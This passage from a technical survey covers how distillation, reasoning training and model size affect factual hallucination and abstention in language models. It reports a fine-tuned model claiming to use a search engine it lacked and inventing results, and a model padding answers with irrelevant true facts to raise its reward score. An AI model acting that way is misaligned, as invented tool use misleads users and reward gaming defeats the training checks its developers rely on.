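Out of a million passages, the student trained on text reproduced 50 that the teacher had memorised and the directly trained model hadn't, compared with 18 for the soft-label student. A small model wouldn't normally learn these passages by itself, so the difference is in the direction the mismatch hypothesis predicts, but the effect is tiny.

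Soft labels can also help in pretraining. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers, mixing soft labels with ordinary text prediction. With the best mixture for each teacher, most students predicted text better than a model trained without a teacher, and got more questions right on 15 multiple-choice tests. The average gain on these tests was at most 4.3%.

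The most capable teacher didn't improve the student the most. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student improved the student's test results by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion parameters improved them by only 2.8%. A teacher that is too much more capable than the student may be harder to learn from, as the mismatch hypothesis suggests. But multiple-choice tests don't let a model abstain, so these results don't measure how readily it guesses.

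### Several answers instead of one

A developer who can only collect a teacher's text could recover some of the teacher's uncertainty by asking each question several times. Suppose the teacher answers the composer question ten times and says Vienna six times, Prague three times and another city once. The average training error is then 0.90 for the matching student and 1.47 for the overconfident one, so repeated sampling favours the matching student, as soft labels do.

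In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained a student model, DistilGPT2, on biomedical questions answered by its larger teacher, GPT-2, which dates from 2019. They measured how similar in meaning the student's answers were to the true ones, on a scale where 1 is identical. The score rose from 0.32 with one teacher answer per question to 0.35 with five. Averaging the teacher's answers, or weighting them by how much they vary, raised it to about 0.37.

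Cui and Pei describe this as reduced hallucination, but they didn't count wrong answers. A false answer can be very similar in meaning to the true one, as "born in 1921" is to "born in 1912". Their evidence on overconfidence is also mixed. In one experiment, students trained on a single answer per question gave less varied answers than their teacher, as overconfident students would. In another, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's.

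Cui and Pei also cite work by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) that uses smoothed teacher labels to reduce hallucination. That work is on summarisation, where the model is given the source document, so it is more relevant to faithfulness than to whether a model answers "I don't know" when it lacks a fact.

### Can a student inherit overconfidence?

A teacher may also pass on bad judgement about which answers are right. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities serve as feedback. Unlike training on fixed text, this gives the student feedback on the mistakes it actually makes. But it works only if the teacher gives the student's right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

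Distillation often doesn't make a student hallucinate more, but the teacher's feedback can favour wrong answers, which could push the student towards them. For a small Gemma 3 student with a 12-billion-parameter teacher, the feedback favoured a wrong answer over a right one on 39% of questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A larger teacher doesn't necessarily help. For a small Qwen 3 student on SuperGPQA, a harder knowledge test, the figure was 60% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 66% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

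Zhan and colleagues then made teachers that were bad to learn from. They trained each teacher to keep its own accuracy while moving its probabilities away from those of a small model. The modified Gemma teacher still got 79% of CommonsenseQA right, but its student's score fell from 69% to 28%. After distillation, the students gave many fluent but false answers to questions they had previously got right, especially knowledge questions.

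Zhan and colleagues conclude that the teacher's overconfidence passed to the student. In their proposed explanation, reinforcement learning rewards the teacher for guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, and the student then copies the teacher's confident manner without having its knowledge. This is plausible, but Zhan and colleagues present the link to reinforcement learning as a hypothesis, and they don't report how confident either model was.

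Their main evidence is that the damaged students often got a question right in at least one of 16 attempts but wrong in the majority vote. This means a student's answers vary, which suggests uncertainty more than confidence. The pattern wasn't clearly a result of the bad teaching, because on MMLU-Pro, another knowledge test, the gap between these two measures was larger for the Gemma model before distillation (37 points) than for the damaged student (26 points). The students may well have been guessing where they should have abstained, but the tests didn't score abstentions separately, so we can't tell whether distillation made this more common.

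The reverse experiment is more relevant to ordinary distillation. When Zhan and colleagues trained teachers to stay closer to a small model, the feedback favoured wrong answers less often, falling from 39% to 33% of questions for Gemma on CommonsenseQA. Students also became more accurate than with standard methods. Like Lu and Liu's results, this suggests that a teacher's fit with its student matters as well as the teacher's ability.

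### Can a student inherit abstention?

Wee and Baghdadi's experiment shows that a student can learn to abstain by training on a teacher's labels. The student trained on the 13B model's labels abstained on 43% to 51% of the test questions. Teaching a student which questions to abstain on is harder.

Suppose a teacher model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and abstains on the other 40, so it never hallucinates. Its student knows only 40 of those 60 answers but copies the teacher's choices of when to answer exactly. The student then gets 20 of its 60 answers wrong, a hallucination rate of 33%, although it abstains exactly as often as its teacher. If it knew only 20 of the answers, its rate would be 67%.

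*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a student may not inherit its teacher's calibration. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic wherever the teacher would succeed and the student would fail. The problem gets worse when a model acts in many steps, because the student's small errors lead it into situations the teacher would never have reached.

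The student in the LLaMA experiment hallucinated at a rate of 11% to 22%, lower than exact copying would suggest. It could not predict which new questions the 13B model would have answered, so its responses probably depended partly on its own familiarity with each question.

A smaller student is unlikely to know many facts that its teacher lacks, so the teacher's abstentions should usually suit it. The teacher's answers are the main source of trouble. But if the teacher is overcautious, as Claude Sonnet 4 may be about obscure facts, the student might learn to withhold facts it knows, which is the other kind of mismatch that Wee and Baghdadi describe. A student of GPT-4.1, which almost always answered, would see hardly any abstentions. These predictions come from the fine-tuning experiments and would need to be tested on real distilled models.

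*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) proposes a way to keep a teacher's skills without copying its confidence. It deals with on-policy distillation in which the teacher has extra information that the student won't have in use. The paper argues that such a teacher always looks too sure, so the student learns a level of confidence that its own abilities don't justify. The proposed method takes the target for confidence from the student instead:

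estimated chance of success = (number of correct attempts) / (number of attempts)

If the student gets three out of ten attempts right, it should learn to express about 30% confidence, no matter how confident the teacher is. When no program can check the answers, the method instead uses agreement among the student's attempts, with help from the teacher.

R-Tuning similarly bases its "I don't know" labels on the model's own answers. A developer can also apply reinforcement learning like TruthRL's after distillation, so that the student learns from its own successes and failures when to abstain. Distillation may leave a student too ready to answer, but later training can correct this, so a low hallucination rate in a finished model doesn't show that it wasn't distilled.

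## Does training for reasoning raise the rate?

Many distilled models are also reasoning models that learned to write long chains of thought by imitating a larger model's. Their developers mostly wanted better mathematics and code, and often didn't test how the training affected factual answers.

The published results seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answers more short factual questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. But in long answers, a smaller share of R1's claims are correct. Separating the results by training recipe and kind of task removes much of the conflict. It is less clear whether reasoning training makes a model more likely to guess, because most studies count only right answers.

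### Three recipes

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sorted reasoning models by how developers had trained them:

- In two-stage training, the developer fine-tunes a model on example chains of thought, then applies reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 this way.
- In reinforcement learning alone, the developer skips the examples and rewards right answers from the start. This is often called "zero-style" training, after AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go from scratch.
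- In distillation, the developer fine-tunes a model on a stronger reasoning model's chains of thought and stops there. DeepSeek made several small models by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's output.

The training problems are mostly mathematics, logic and code, because a program can check those answers. Very little of the training covers facts such as birthplaces or founding years.

Yao and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a version that had no reasoning training. They used SimpleQA and 17,944 TriviaQA questions, all closed-book. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after that training.

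| Recipe | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Two-stage | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Two-stage | GLM-4-9B and GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Two-stage | GLM-4-32B and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
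| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation | Llama 3.1 8B and its R1 student | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation | Llama 3.3 70B and its R1 student | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B and its R1 student | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
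| Distillation | Qwen2.5-32B and its R1 student | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B, before and after | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four two-stage models gained accuracy on both tests. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy in five of six comparisons, and MiMo lost about two thirds of its right answers on TriviaQA. Averaged over the two tests, the distilled models lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points, with Llama 3.1 8B falling the most, from 35.2% to 25.6%. In both the Llama and the Qwen2.5 pairs, the smaller student lost more, as the knowledge-mismatch hypothesis predicts, though four students are too few to settle it.

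### How much the table can prove

Yao and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy as hallucination, but they don't count abstentions. The distilled Llama's accuracy fell by 9.6 points, and it could have given either wrong answers or "I don't know" in place of the right ones. R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA correctly, so its share of wrong answers could in principle be anything from 0 to 71.5%.

The baselines also differ. All eight models in the lower two groups are compared with base models, which have only been pretrained. Yao and colleagues showed the base models the format with three worked examples. A base model prompted this way will attempt nearly everything, while a finished assistant may have learned to abstain, so some of the apparent loss might come from ordinary post-training. Three of the four two-stage models are compared with finished assistants, which makes a gain easier to get.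 The fourth, GLM-4-Z1-32B, beat a base model on both tests, which is some evidence that the training recipe matters, though from only one model.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared released models and trained none themselves. The models also differ in data, length of training and developer. Qwen3-32B graded the answers and was one of the models tested, but this is probably a smaller problem, since the same grader marked each pair before and after.

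An older experiment has a cleaner before-and-after comparison. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, on 10,750 examples derived from mathematical chains of thought by OpenAI's o1. Accuracy barely changed on SimpleQA (10.6% to 10.4%) and fell slightly on a Chinese version (47.1% to 45.8%). It fell more on the general questions in ChineseFactEval, from 69.1% to 62.7%. The new model sometimes wrote that it was using a search engine, which it didn't have, and then made up the results. It got better at rejecting false answers planted in the question, from 89.7% to 92.7%.

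### How a chain of thought goes wrong

Yao and colleagues checked the wrong answers of one model from each recipe for two faults, flaw repetition and think–answer mismatch. In flaw repetition, the model keeps returning to the same bad idea. For example, when asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same invented quotation until it reached its length limit. In think–answer mismatch, the model's final answer contradicts its reasoning. A distilled Qwen model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, which the answer key marks as correct, but then answered Fred Hager.

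Flaw repetition appeared in about 6% of the two-stage model's wrong answers, 15–18% of DeepMath-Zero's and 10–18% of the distilled model's. Mismatches were rarer, at 4–5% for DeepMath-Zero and under 2% for the others. Even for DeepMath-Zero, the two faults together appeared in less than a quarter of the wrong answers. Yao and colleagues also mark a run wrong if it ends in endless repetition and gives no answer. Such a run doesn't present a false statement as fact, so part of the accuracy loss isn't hallucination in the usual sense.

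To measure calibration, they also asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For example, if answers that a model gives nine times out of ten are right 70% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.2. The error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for the two-stage GLM model, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B. It rose less for the R1 student based on Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.112 to 0.127. Where calibration gets worse, agreement between repeated answers becomes a poorer guide to when the model should abstain.

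DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA after training, but it probably still holds most of the facts and has become worse at producing them. Training changed its parameters nearly 300 times less, on average, than it changed those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose score rose. It is hard to see how such small changes could have erased more than a third of what DeepMath-Zero could recall.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, offer a mathematical reason why reinforcement learning might do this. (This Li is not the one who wrote the obscure-facts test.) Suppose a right answer earns 1, anything else earns 0, and the model is right with probability *p*. Most attempts then produce no training signal, and a few produce a large one. The noise in the signal, relative to its average, is:

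variance / average² = (1 − *p*) / *p*

This is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time. At *p* = 0, a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 every time, so training never pushes it to change. Li and Ng add that the model has to keep its answers varied to find right ones by chance, which also means more false ones.

The argument explains why this kind of training works badly on questions a model can rarely answer. It doesn't by itself explain why two-stage models, which get similar rewards, became more accurate. Perhaps fine-tuning on good chains first raises *p*, which makes the later rewards less noisy.

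### Short answers, choices and long texts

Li and Ng tested R1 against V3 too, and found that R1 hallucinated more on all three of their benchmarks. The R1-distilled models also did worse than the Qwen and Llama assistants Li and Ng paired them with. Their tasks differed from SimpleQA. In HaluEval, the model sees a question with two candidate answers and must pick the correct one. Li and Ng read 200 cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to a false step in its chain of thought.

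On the other two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and its Chinese counterpart HalluQA, the model writes an answer and a grader decides whether it is truthful. TruthfulQA counts noncommittal replies as truthful, so a model that starts guessing more will score lower on it but higher on accuracy, because some of its guesses are right. R1 could have started guessing more, which would make both sets of results correct, but neither study reports how often it abstained.

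The loss of factual accuracy is clearest in long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six sets of prompts that call for detailed answers, such as short biographies. A program called VeriScore split each reply into claims and searched Google for support for each one. On average, 55.0% of V3's claims had support, against 44.7% of R1's. The figures were 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 38.3% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same company.

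QwQ included more supported claims per reply than its counterpart, 27 against 22, so its lower precision was partly a trade-off for more detail. R1 had both fewer supported claims per reply than V3 and a lower share of supported claims. An unsupported claim may still be true, because a search can miss obscure facts, but this affects both models in a pair. GPT-4o, judging helpfulness, still preferred R1's replies 55% of the time and QwQ's 68%, so a developer who relied on such a judge would have seen an improvement.

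The difference between short and long answers may come from how much reasoning each claim gets. On a SimpleQA question, the model spends its whole chain of thought finding one name or date. A biography may contain fifty claims, and the model can't go over each one as carefully. This explanation is a guess. Chen and colleagues hypothesize only that training on mathematics and code neglects factuality.

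*HalluWorld* (2026) found a similar split in newer models when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on questions about material in the prompt. With thinking on, Sonnet's error rate on what the material directly showed fell from 2.8% to 1.1%, but its error rate on what would happen next or why rose from 19.7% to 24.0%. Opus changed by similar amounts. Thinking seems to help when the model can check its answer against something, and to give it more opportunity to make things up when it can't.

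### Turning thinking on and off

Many current models can answer with or without a chain of thought. Comparing the two modes holds the model's stored knowledge fixed, which the comparisons between V3 and R1 cannot do. However, it measures the effect of thinking before answering, not the effect of the training that taught the model to think.

Li compared 30 such pairs on the obscure-facts test. Accuracy rose in 18 of them, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gains were largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the hardest tier, where the models have hardly any stored facts to retrieve.

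Thinking before answering can raise a model's average accuracy while still making many of its correct answers wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to individual TriviaQA questions with and without thinking in five sizes of Qwen 3. Thinking corrected 10–12% of all answers and turned another 5–8% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about 7 points in the smallest model and 4 in the largest. For example, one Qwen model correctly said that Australia administers Christmas Island when it answered directly, but when it thought first, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Some of these changes must be chance, because the models' answers are partly random and would occasionally differ between two runs in the same mode.

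It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", which has no steps to work through. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that models store many facts they can't readily recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if a model could supply it, without thinking, when given the passage that led up to it. It counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, with two wordings in each direction (where Oasis first played, and which band first played at that club).

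GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% directly. With thinking on, they failed to recall only 11–12%. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but couldn't be recalled directly, and only 5–20% of those that weren't stored. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on the least-read pages and 11 on the most-read ones.

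Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, so these models would probably have stored the answers to a much smaller share of Li's harder questions. Calderon and colleagues also left unattempted answers out of their scores. Their results therefore show what a model can recall, but not whether thinking makes it more likely to guess.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why thinking helps, one of which is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for the real chains. The filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens.

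The other reason is that recalling related facts leads the model to the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but did so correctly after listing the kings in order. The content of the reasoning chain mattered most when the model had many attempts at a question, where it accounted for most of the gain.

The related facts in a reasoning chain can be false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of chains with only true facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. Hard questions explain a good part of this gap, since they produce both false facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question, the gap was clearly smaller but did not disappear.

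### Does thinking make a model guess more?

All of this evidence concerns accuracy. The evidence on readiness to guess is thin and points in different directions.

Thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more cautious, and Li suspects it did the same to Grok 4.20 and some of Xiaomi's MiMo models. It had the opposite effect on Qwen 3 in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which asked models to spot false statements. With thinking on, the Qwen models caught more false statements but answered "uncertain" less often.

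*PhantomBench*, the test with made-up concepts, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than others. But giving a model more time to think didn't raise the rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. At medium and high effort, it tended to exceed the length limit before finishing, so the comparison isn't entirely reliable.

OpenAI's figures from April 2025 started much of this debate. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI compared the two models with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. All three are reasoning models and are now out of date. The last column can be calculated from the other two if the remaining replies were abstentions.

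| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 16/53 = 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 33/41 = 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 48/64 = 75% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more right ones and more wrong ones. The last column supports this. o3 had better knowledge than o1 but still gave twice as many wrong answers, because it answered nearly every question. More frequent guessing added about 24 points to o3's error share and better knowledge removed about 7, by the method used earlier for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

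Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, so these numbers don't prove that reasoning causes hallucination, although people often cite them as proof. Something else in o3's training must have changed how often it abstained. A few months later, gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a reasoning model, declined to answer about half of the questions in SimpleQA.

In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources on whether improving a model's reasoning makes it less reliable on facts. None established such an effect under matched conditions. Huang and colleagues' experiment falls short because they measured the gain in mathematics on one Qwen model and the factual losses on another.

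### Rewarding true statements

If the trouble comes from rewarding only mathematics and code, rewarding facts should reverse it. Chen and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, which they first fine-tuned on chains of thought about factual questions. They then used reinforcement learning with a score made of three parts:

score = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* × ln(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if a judge prefers the reply to the original model's, otherwise 0)

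*T* is the number of claims in the reply, and *F* is the number of those claims that are supported. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, weighted by *λ*, and the third rewards relevance, weighted by *μ*.

Chen and colleagues needed the relevance part of the reward because the model could score well on precision and detail by adding true but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version correctly called him an immigration attorney, then listed many true facts about immigration law. When training rewarded precision and detail but not relevance, 74.5% of claims were supported, but the judge preferred the original model's replies 63% of the time.

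Their main version used only precision and relevance. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and unsupported claims per reply fell from 22 to 11. The replies also contained more supported claims, and the judge slightly preferred them. About 11 of the 23 percentage points gained in the share of supported claims came from the fine-tuning stage. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because training and the final test both used VeriScore, though the test used a slower version, and nobody checked the claims by hand.

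For short answers, Wang and colleagues reward thinking only when it beats answering directly. The model answers each training question six times with thinking and twice without. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, and training compares each score with the average for all eight. Suppose both direct answers are right and all six answers with thinking are wrong. If training compared only those six, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing, which is the problem Li and Ng describe. With the direct answers included, the average is −0.5, so training makes the direct answers more likely and the faulty reasoning less likely.

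Average accuracy on six question sets rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions added only 0.5 and 0.3 points. Qwen3-4B's 2.7-point gain disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained it on random questions instead of ones where the two modes gave clearly different results.

Models seem able to become more factual without getting worse at mathematics. Wang and colleagues' models got slightly better at competition problems. *FARCA* (2026), which gives separate credit to true and false parts of a chain of thought, improved Qwen2.5-3B on four hallucination tests and on mathematics.

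However, Wang and colleagues' scoring does not discourage guessing, because "I don't know" earns the same −1 as a wrong answer. After training, Qwen3-4B still answered only 7% of SimpleQA questions correctly. If it guesses on all the others, its hallucination rate is still 100%, and better recall has lowered the share of all questions it gets wrong by less than 3 points. Giving abstention a score of 0, as TruthRL does, would be a small change to the same method.

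## Do vendors' small and compressed models hallucinate more than their flagships?

A vendor's lightweight variant usually contains less factual knowledge than its flagship, so it answers fewer questions correctly. But it doesn't always give more wrong answers, because some small models abstain far more often than large ones. Each of the four pairs below compares two models on the same test. The last two columns split the change in error share, in percentage points, between knowledge and guessing, using the method applied earlier to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

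| Flagship → cheaper model | Test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error share | Due to knowledge | Due to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-4o-mini | SimpleQA | 38% → 9% | 98% → 99% | 61% → 91% | +29 | +1 |
| o3 → o4-mini | PersonQA | 59% → 36% | 80% → 75% | 33% → 48% | +18 | −3 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus → Claude 4.5 Haiku | AA-Omniscience, original | 36% → 16% | 48% → 26% | 31% → 22% | +7 | −16 |
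| Claude Fable 5.1 → Claude Opus 5.5 | AA-Omniscience, revised | 68% → 65% | 69% → 50% | 22% → 17% | +2 | −6 |

GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini gave more wrong answers than their flagships, almost entirely because they had less knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half as much knowledge as Claude 4.1 Opus but still gave fewer wrong answers.

The Anthropic pairs aren't perfectly matched. Haiku came out about two months after Opus 4.1, while Opus 5.5 is newer than Fable 5.1 and isn't a small model. Fable 5.1's rate is calculated from the accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 listed by Artificial Analysis, which together imply about 22% wrong answers.

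Unlike o4-mini, OpenAI's next mini model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than its flagship, gpt-5-thinking (26% against 40%). The mini's hallucination rate was 33%, and the flagship's must have been at least 40%, because a hallucination rate can't be lower than the share of questions answered wrongly. OpenAI's current pair is much closer on AA-Omniscience, where the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a hallucination rate four points below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

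Some lightweight variants know nearly as much as their flagships. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis measured accuracy at 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54% for Gemini 3 Flash. On Li's line relating size to accuracy, a two-point gap corresponds to a model only about a quarter smaller. Li used a different test, so this is a very rough guide, but either Flash is fairly large or Google was good at fitting facts into a small model.

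In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, the smaller model guesses somewhat more than the larger one on Li's test, the opposite of the pattern in Anthropic's models. In other families, size makes hardly any difference. The September 2026 leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues gives 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B, which, judging by the names, has about thirteen times as many parameters.

A new release can change the hallucination rate more than any step down shown in the table. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

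Vendors of small models now have a particular reason to train them to abstain. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy at 10% of the company's main index and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. A model therefore gains 2 points on the index if its hallucination rate falls by 40 points. Gaining as much from knowledge would take a 20-point rise in accuracy, which on Li's line requires about 18 times as many parameters. This incentive can't explain Claude 4.5 Haiku, though, because Anthropic released it before AA-Omniscience existed.

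### Sizes within open families

Open models allow a cleaner comparison because their parameter counts are public and a vendor usually trains all sizes of a family in much the same way. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 121 models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy in *aiXamine*. Their hallucination score is the average of seven of these tests, and higher is better. SimpleQA and TriviaQA measure factual knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether a model contradicts itself when it writes the same biography several times. The other three mostly check whether a model keeps to the material in the prompt.

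| Family | Hallucination score by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8B: 32.0, 2B: 37.9, 4B: 68.8, 9B: 70.5, 27B: 71.5, 122B: 73.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 33.2, 4B: 50.9, 12B: 57.1, 27B: 58.3 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B: 71.2, E4B: 70.7, 26B: 73.2, 31B: 75.7 |
| gpt-oss | 20B: 59.7, 120B: 64.2 |

Qwen 3.5's score more than doubles between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, then rises by only about 4 points between 4 and 122 billion. Deniz and colleagues see a similar plateau in their overall scores and conclude that beyond roughly 4 billion parameters, post-training matters more than size. The two Gemma generations support this. Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2 billion "effective" parameters, scores 13 points higher than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

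Li's line doesn't flatten at 4 billion parameters, probably because all of Li's questions require stored facts and most of these seven tests don't. Even the SimpleQA part of the score seems to measure more than knowledge. GPT-5 mini scored 73 on it, but answered only 22% of the questions correctly in OpenAI's own test. It either answered correctly or declined to answer 74% of them, so Deniz and colleagues probably give credit for abstaining, although they call the measure accuracy.

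The leaderboard's labels could easily lead readers to mistake lightweight variants for flagships. The model listed as "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude 4.5 Haiku, and "Gemini 3" is Gemini 3 Flash. These three have the best hallucination scores in the published results, from 80.8 to 83.9. GPT-4o, an older flagship, scores 77.5. So lightweight variants can do well on a test that rewards caution, but the leaderboard includes none of the flagships their vendors sold at the same time.

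Deniz and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and the student that DeepSeek made by training it on R1's output. The student did worse on hallucination, scoring 45.8 to the original's 62.0. They attribute such losses to the overconfidence that comes from training on a teacher's exact text, as in the earlier example of the obscure composer. Feedback from the teacher on the student's own writing could correct this, but the method they describe requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which R1 and Llama don't.

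Part of the loss may have occurred because Deniz and colleagues cut replies off at 2,048 tokens, which a model that writes long chains of thought can use up before it answers. On classification tasks with deliberately misleading wording, the Llama student scored 2.6, compared with 56.9 for the original. These tasks offer two or three possible answers, so random guessing would usually score over 30. On sentiment questions about texts rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, the score fell from 79.4 to 10.0. Such low scores suggest that many replies contained no usable answer. Missing answers could also have lowered the student's hallucination score without any false statements.

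### What vendors disclose

The difference in hallucination rate between a flagship and its mini version doesn't measure the effect of distillation. The vendor may have distilled the mini, pruned a larger model (removed some of its parameters), trained a new one from scratch, or combined these methods. Vendors seldom disclose which methods they used.

Vendors often don't disclose a model's size either. Willison noted that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on Artificial Analysis' main index, but he could only presume that Luna was much bigger. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes the company's newest small model as the fastest and most efficient in its family, built for "high-volume, cost-sensitive work", but that description doesn't cover how the model was trained.

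GPT-5 mini's knowledge cutoff is four months earlier than GPT-5's, which is weak evidence about how OpenAI made it. A model pruned from the finished GPT-5 would probably retain some information from those four months, so OpenAI more likely trained the mini separately. OpenAI could still have used GPT-5 or another model as a teacher.

Some vendors have disclosed more:

- Google trained all sizes of Gemma 3 on the probabilities of a larger model during pretraining, and used a larger teacher again in post-training. It also distilled Gemini 2.5 Flash.
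- Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them with soft labels from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.
- Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen 3 models first on larger Qwen models' output, then with those models' feedback on the students' own writing.
- DeepSeek made its small R1 models by output distillation.

Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 both learned from soft labels in pretraining, but on Li's fifth tier the Gemma 3 models almost always guessed and the two small Llama 3.2 models hardly ever did. This suggests that distillation alone doesn't determine how readily a model guesses. The difference probably arose in post-training. One speculative explanation is that Gemma 3 learned to guess from a teacher that guessed at almost everything, as Gemini 3 Pro still did later in 2025.

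### Wrong answers as a clue to shared origins

Outsiders can sometimes find out whether two models are related from the wrong answers they share, as in Li's comparison of GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. Li calculates:

similarity = (questions with the same wrong answer) / (questions that both models got wrong)

Unrelated models seldom give the same wrong answer, because a question such as when a museum opened has hundreds of possible wrong answers. Li takes a similarity above 0.30 as a sign of shared parameters, and one above 0.10 as a sign of common lineage, such as two different rounds of post-training on the same base model. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro have a similarity of 0.56, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of Pro as GPT-5 with more computation for each answer. The two GLM models have a similarity of only about 0.01.

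A high similarity between a mini and its flagship would suggest that the vendor built one from the other's parameters, but a low similarity wouldn't rule out distillation. A student that starts with its own parameters can pick up only the teacher's mistakes that appear in its training material. If that material consists of solutions to mathematics problems, it will contain few factual errors such as wrong opening dates for museums. The student could therefore learn a great deal from its teacher and still have a similarity below 0.10.

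Many pairs also have too few wrong answers to compare reliably, only 7 to 71. With seven, one chance match gives a similarity of 0.14, which is enough to suggest common lineage. With 71, a pair with a true similarity of 0.10 could easily score anywhere from 0.03 to 0.17.

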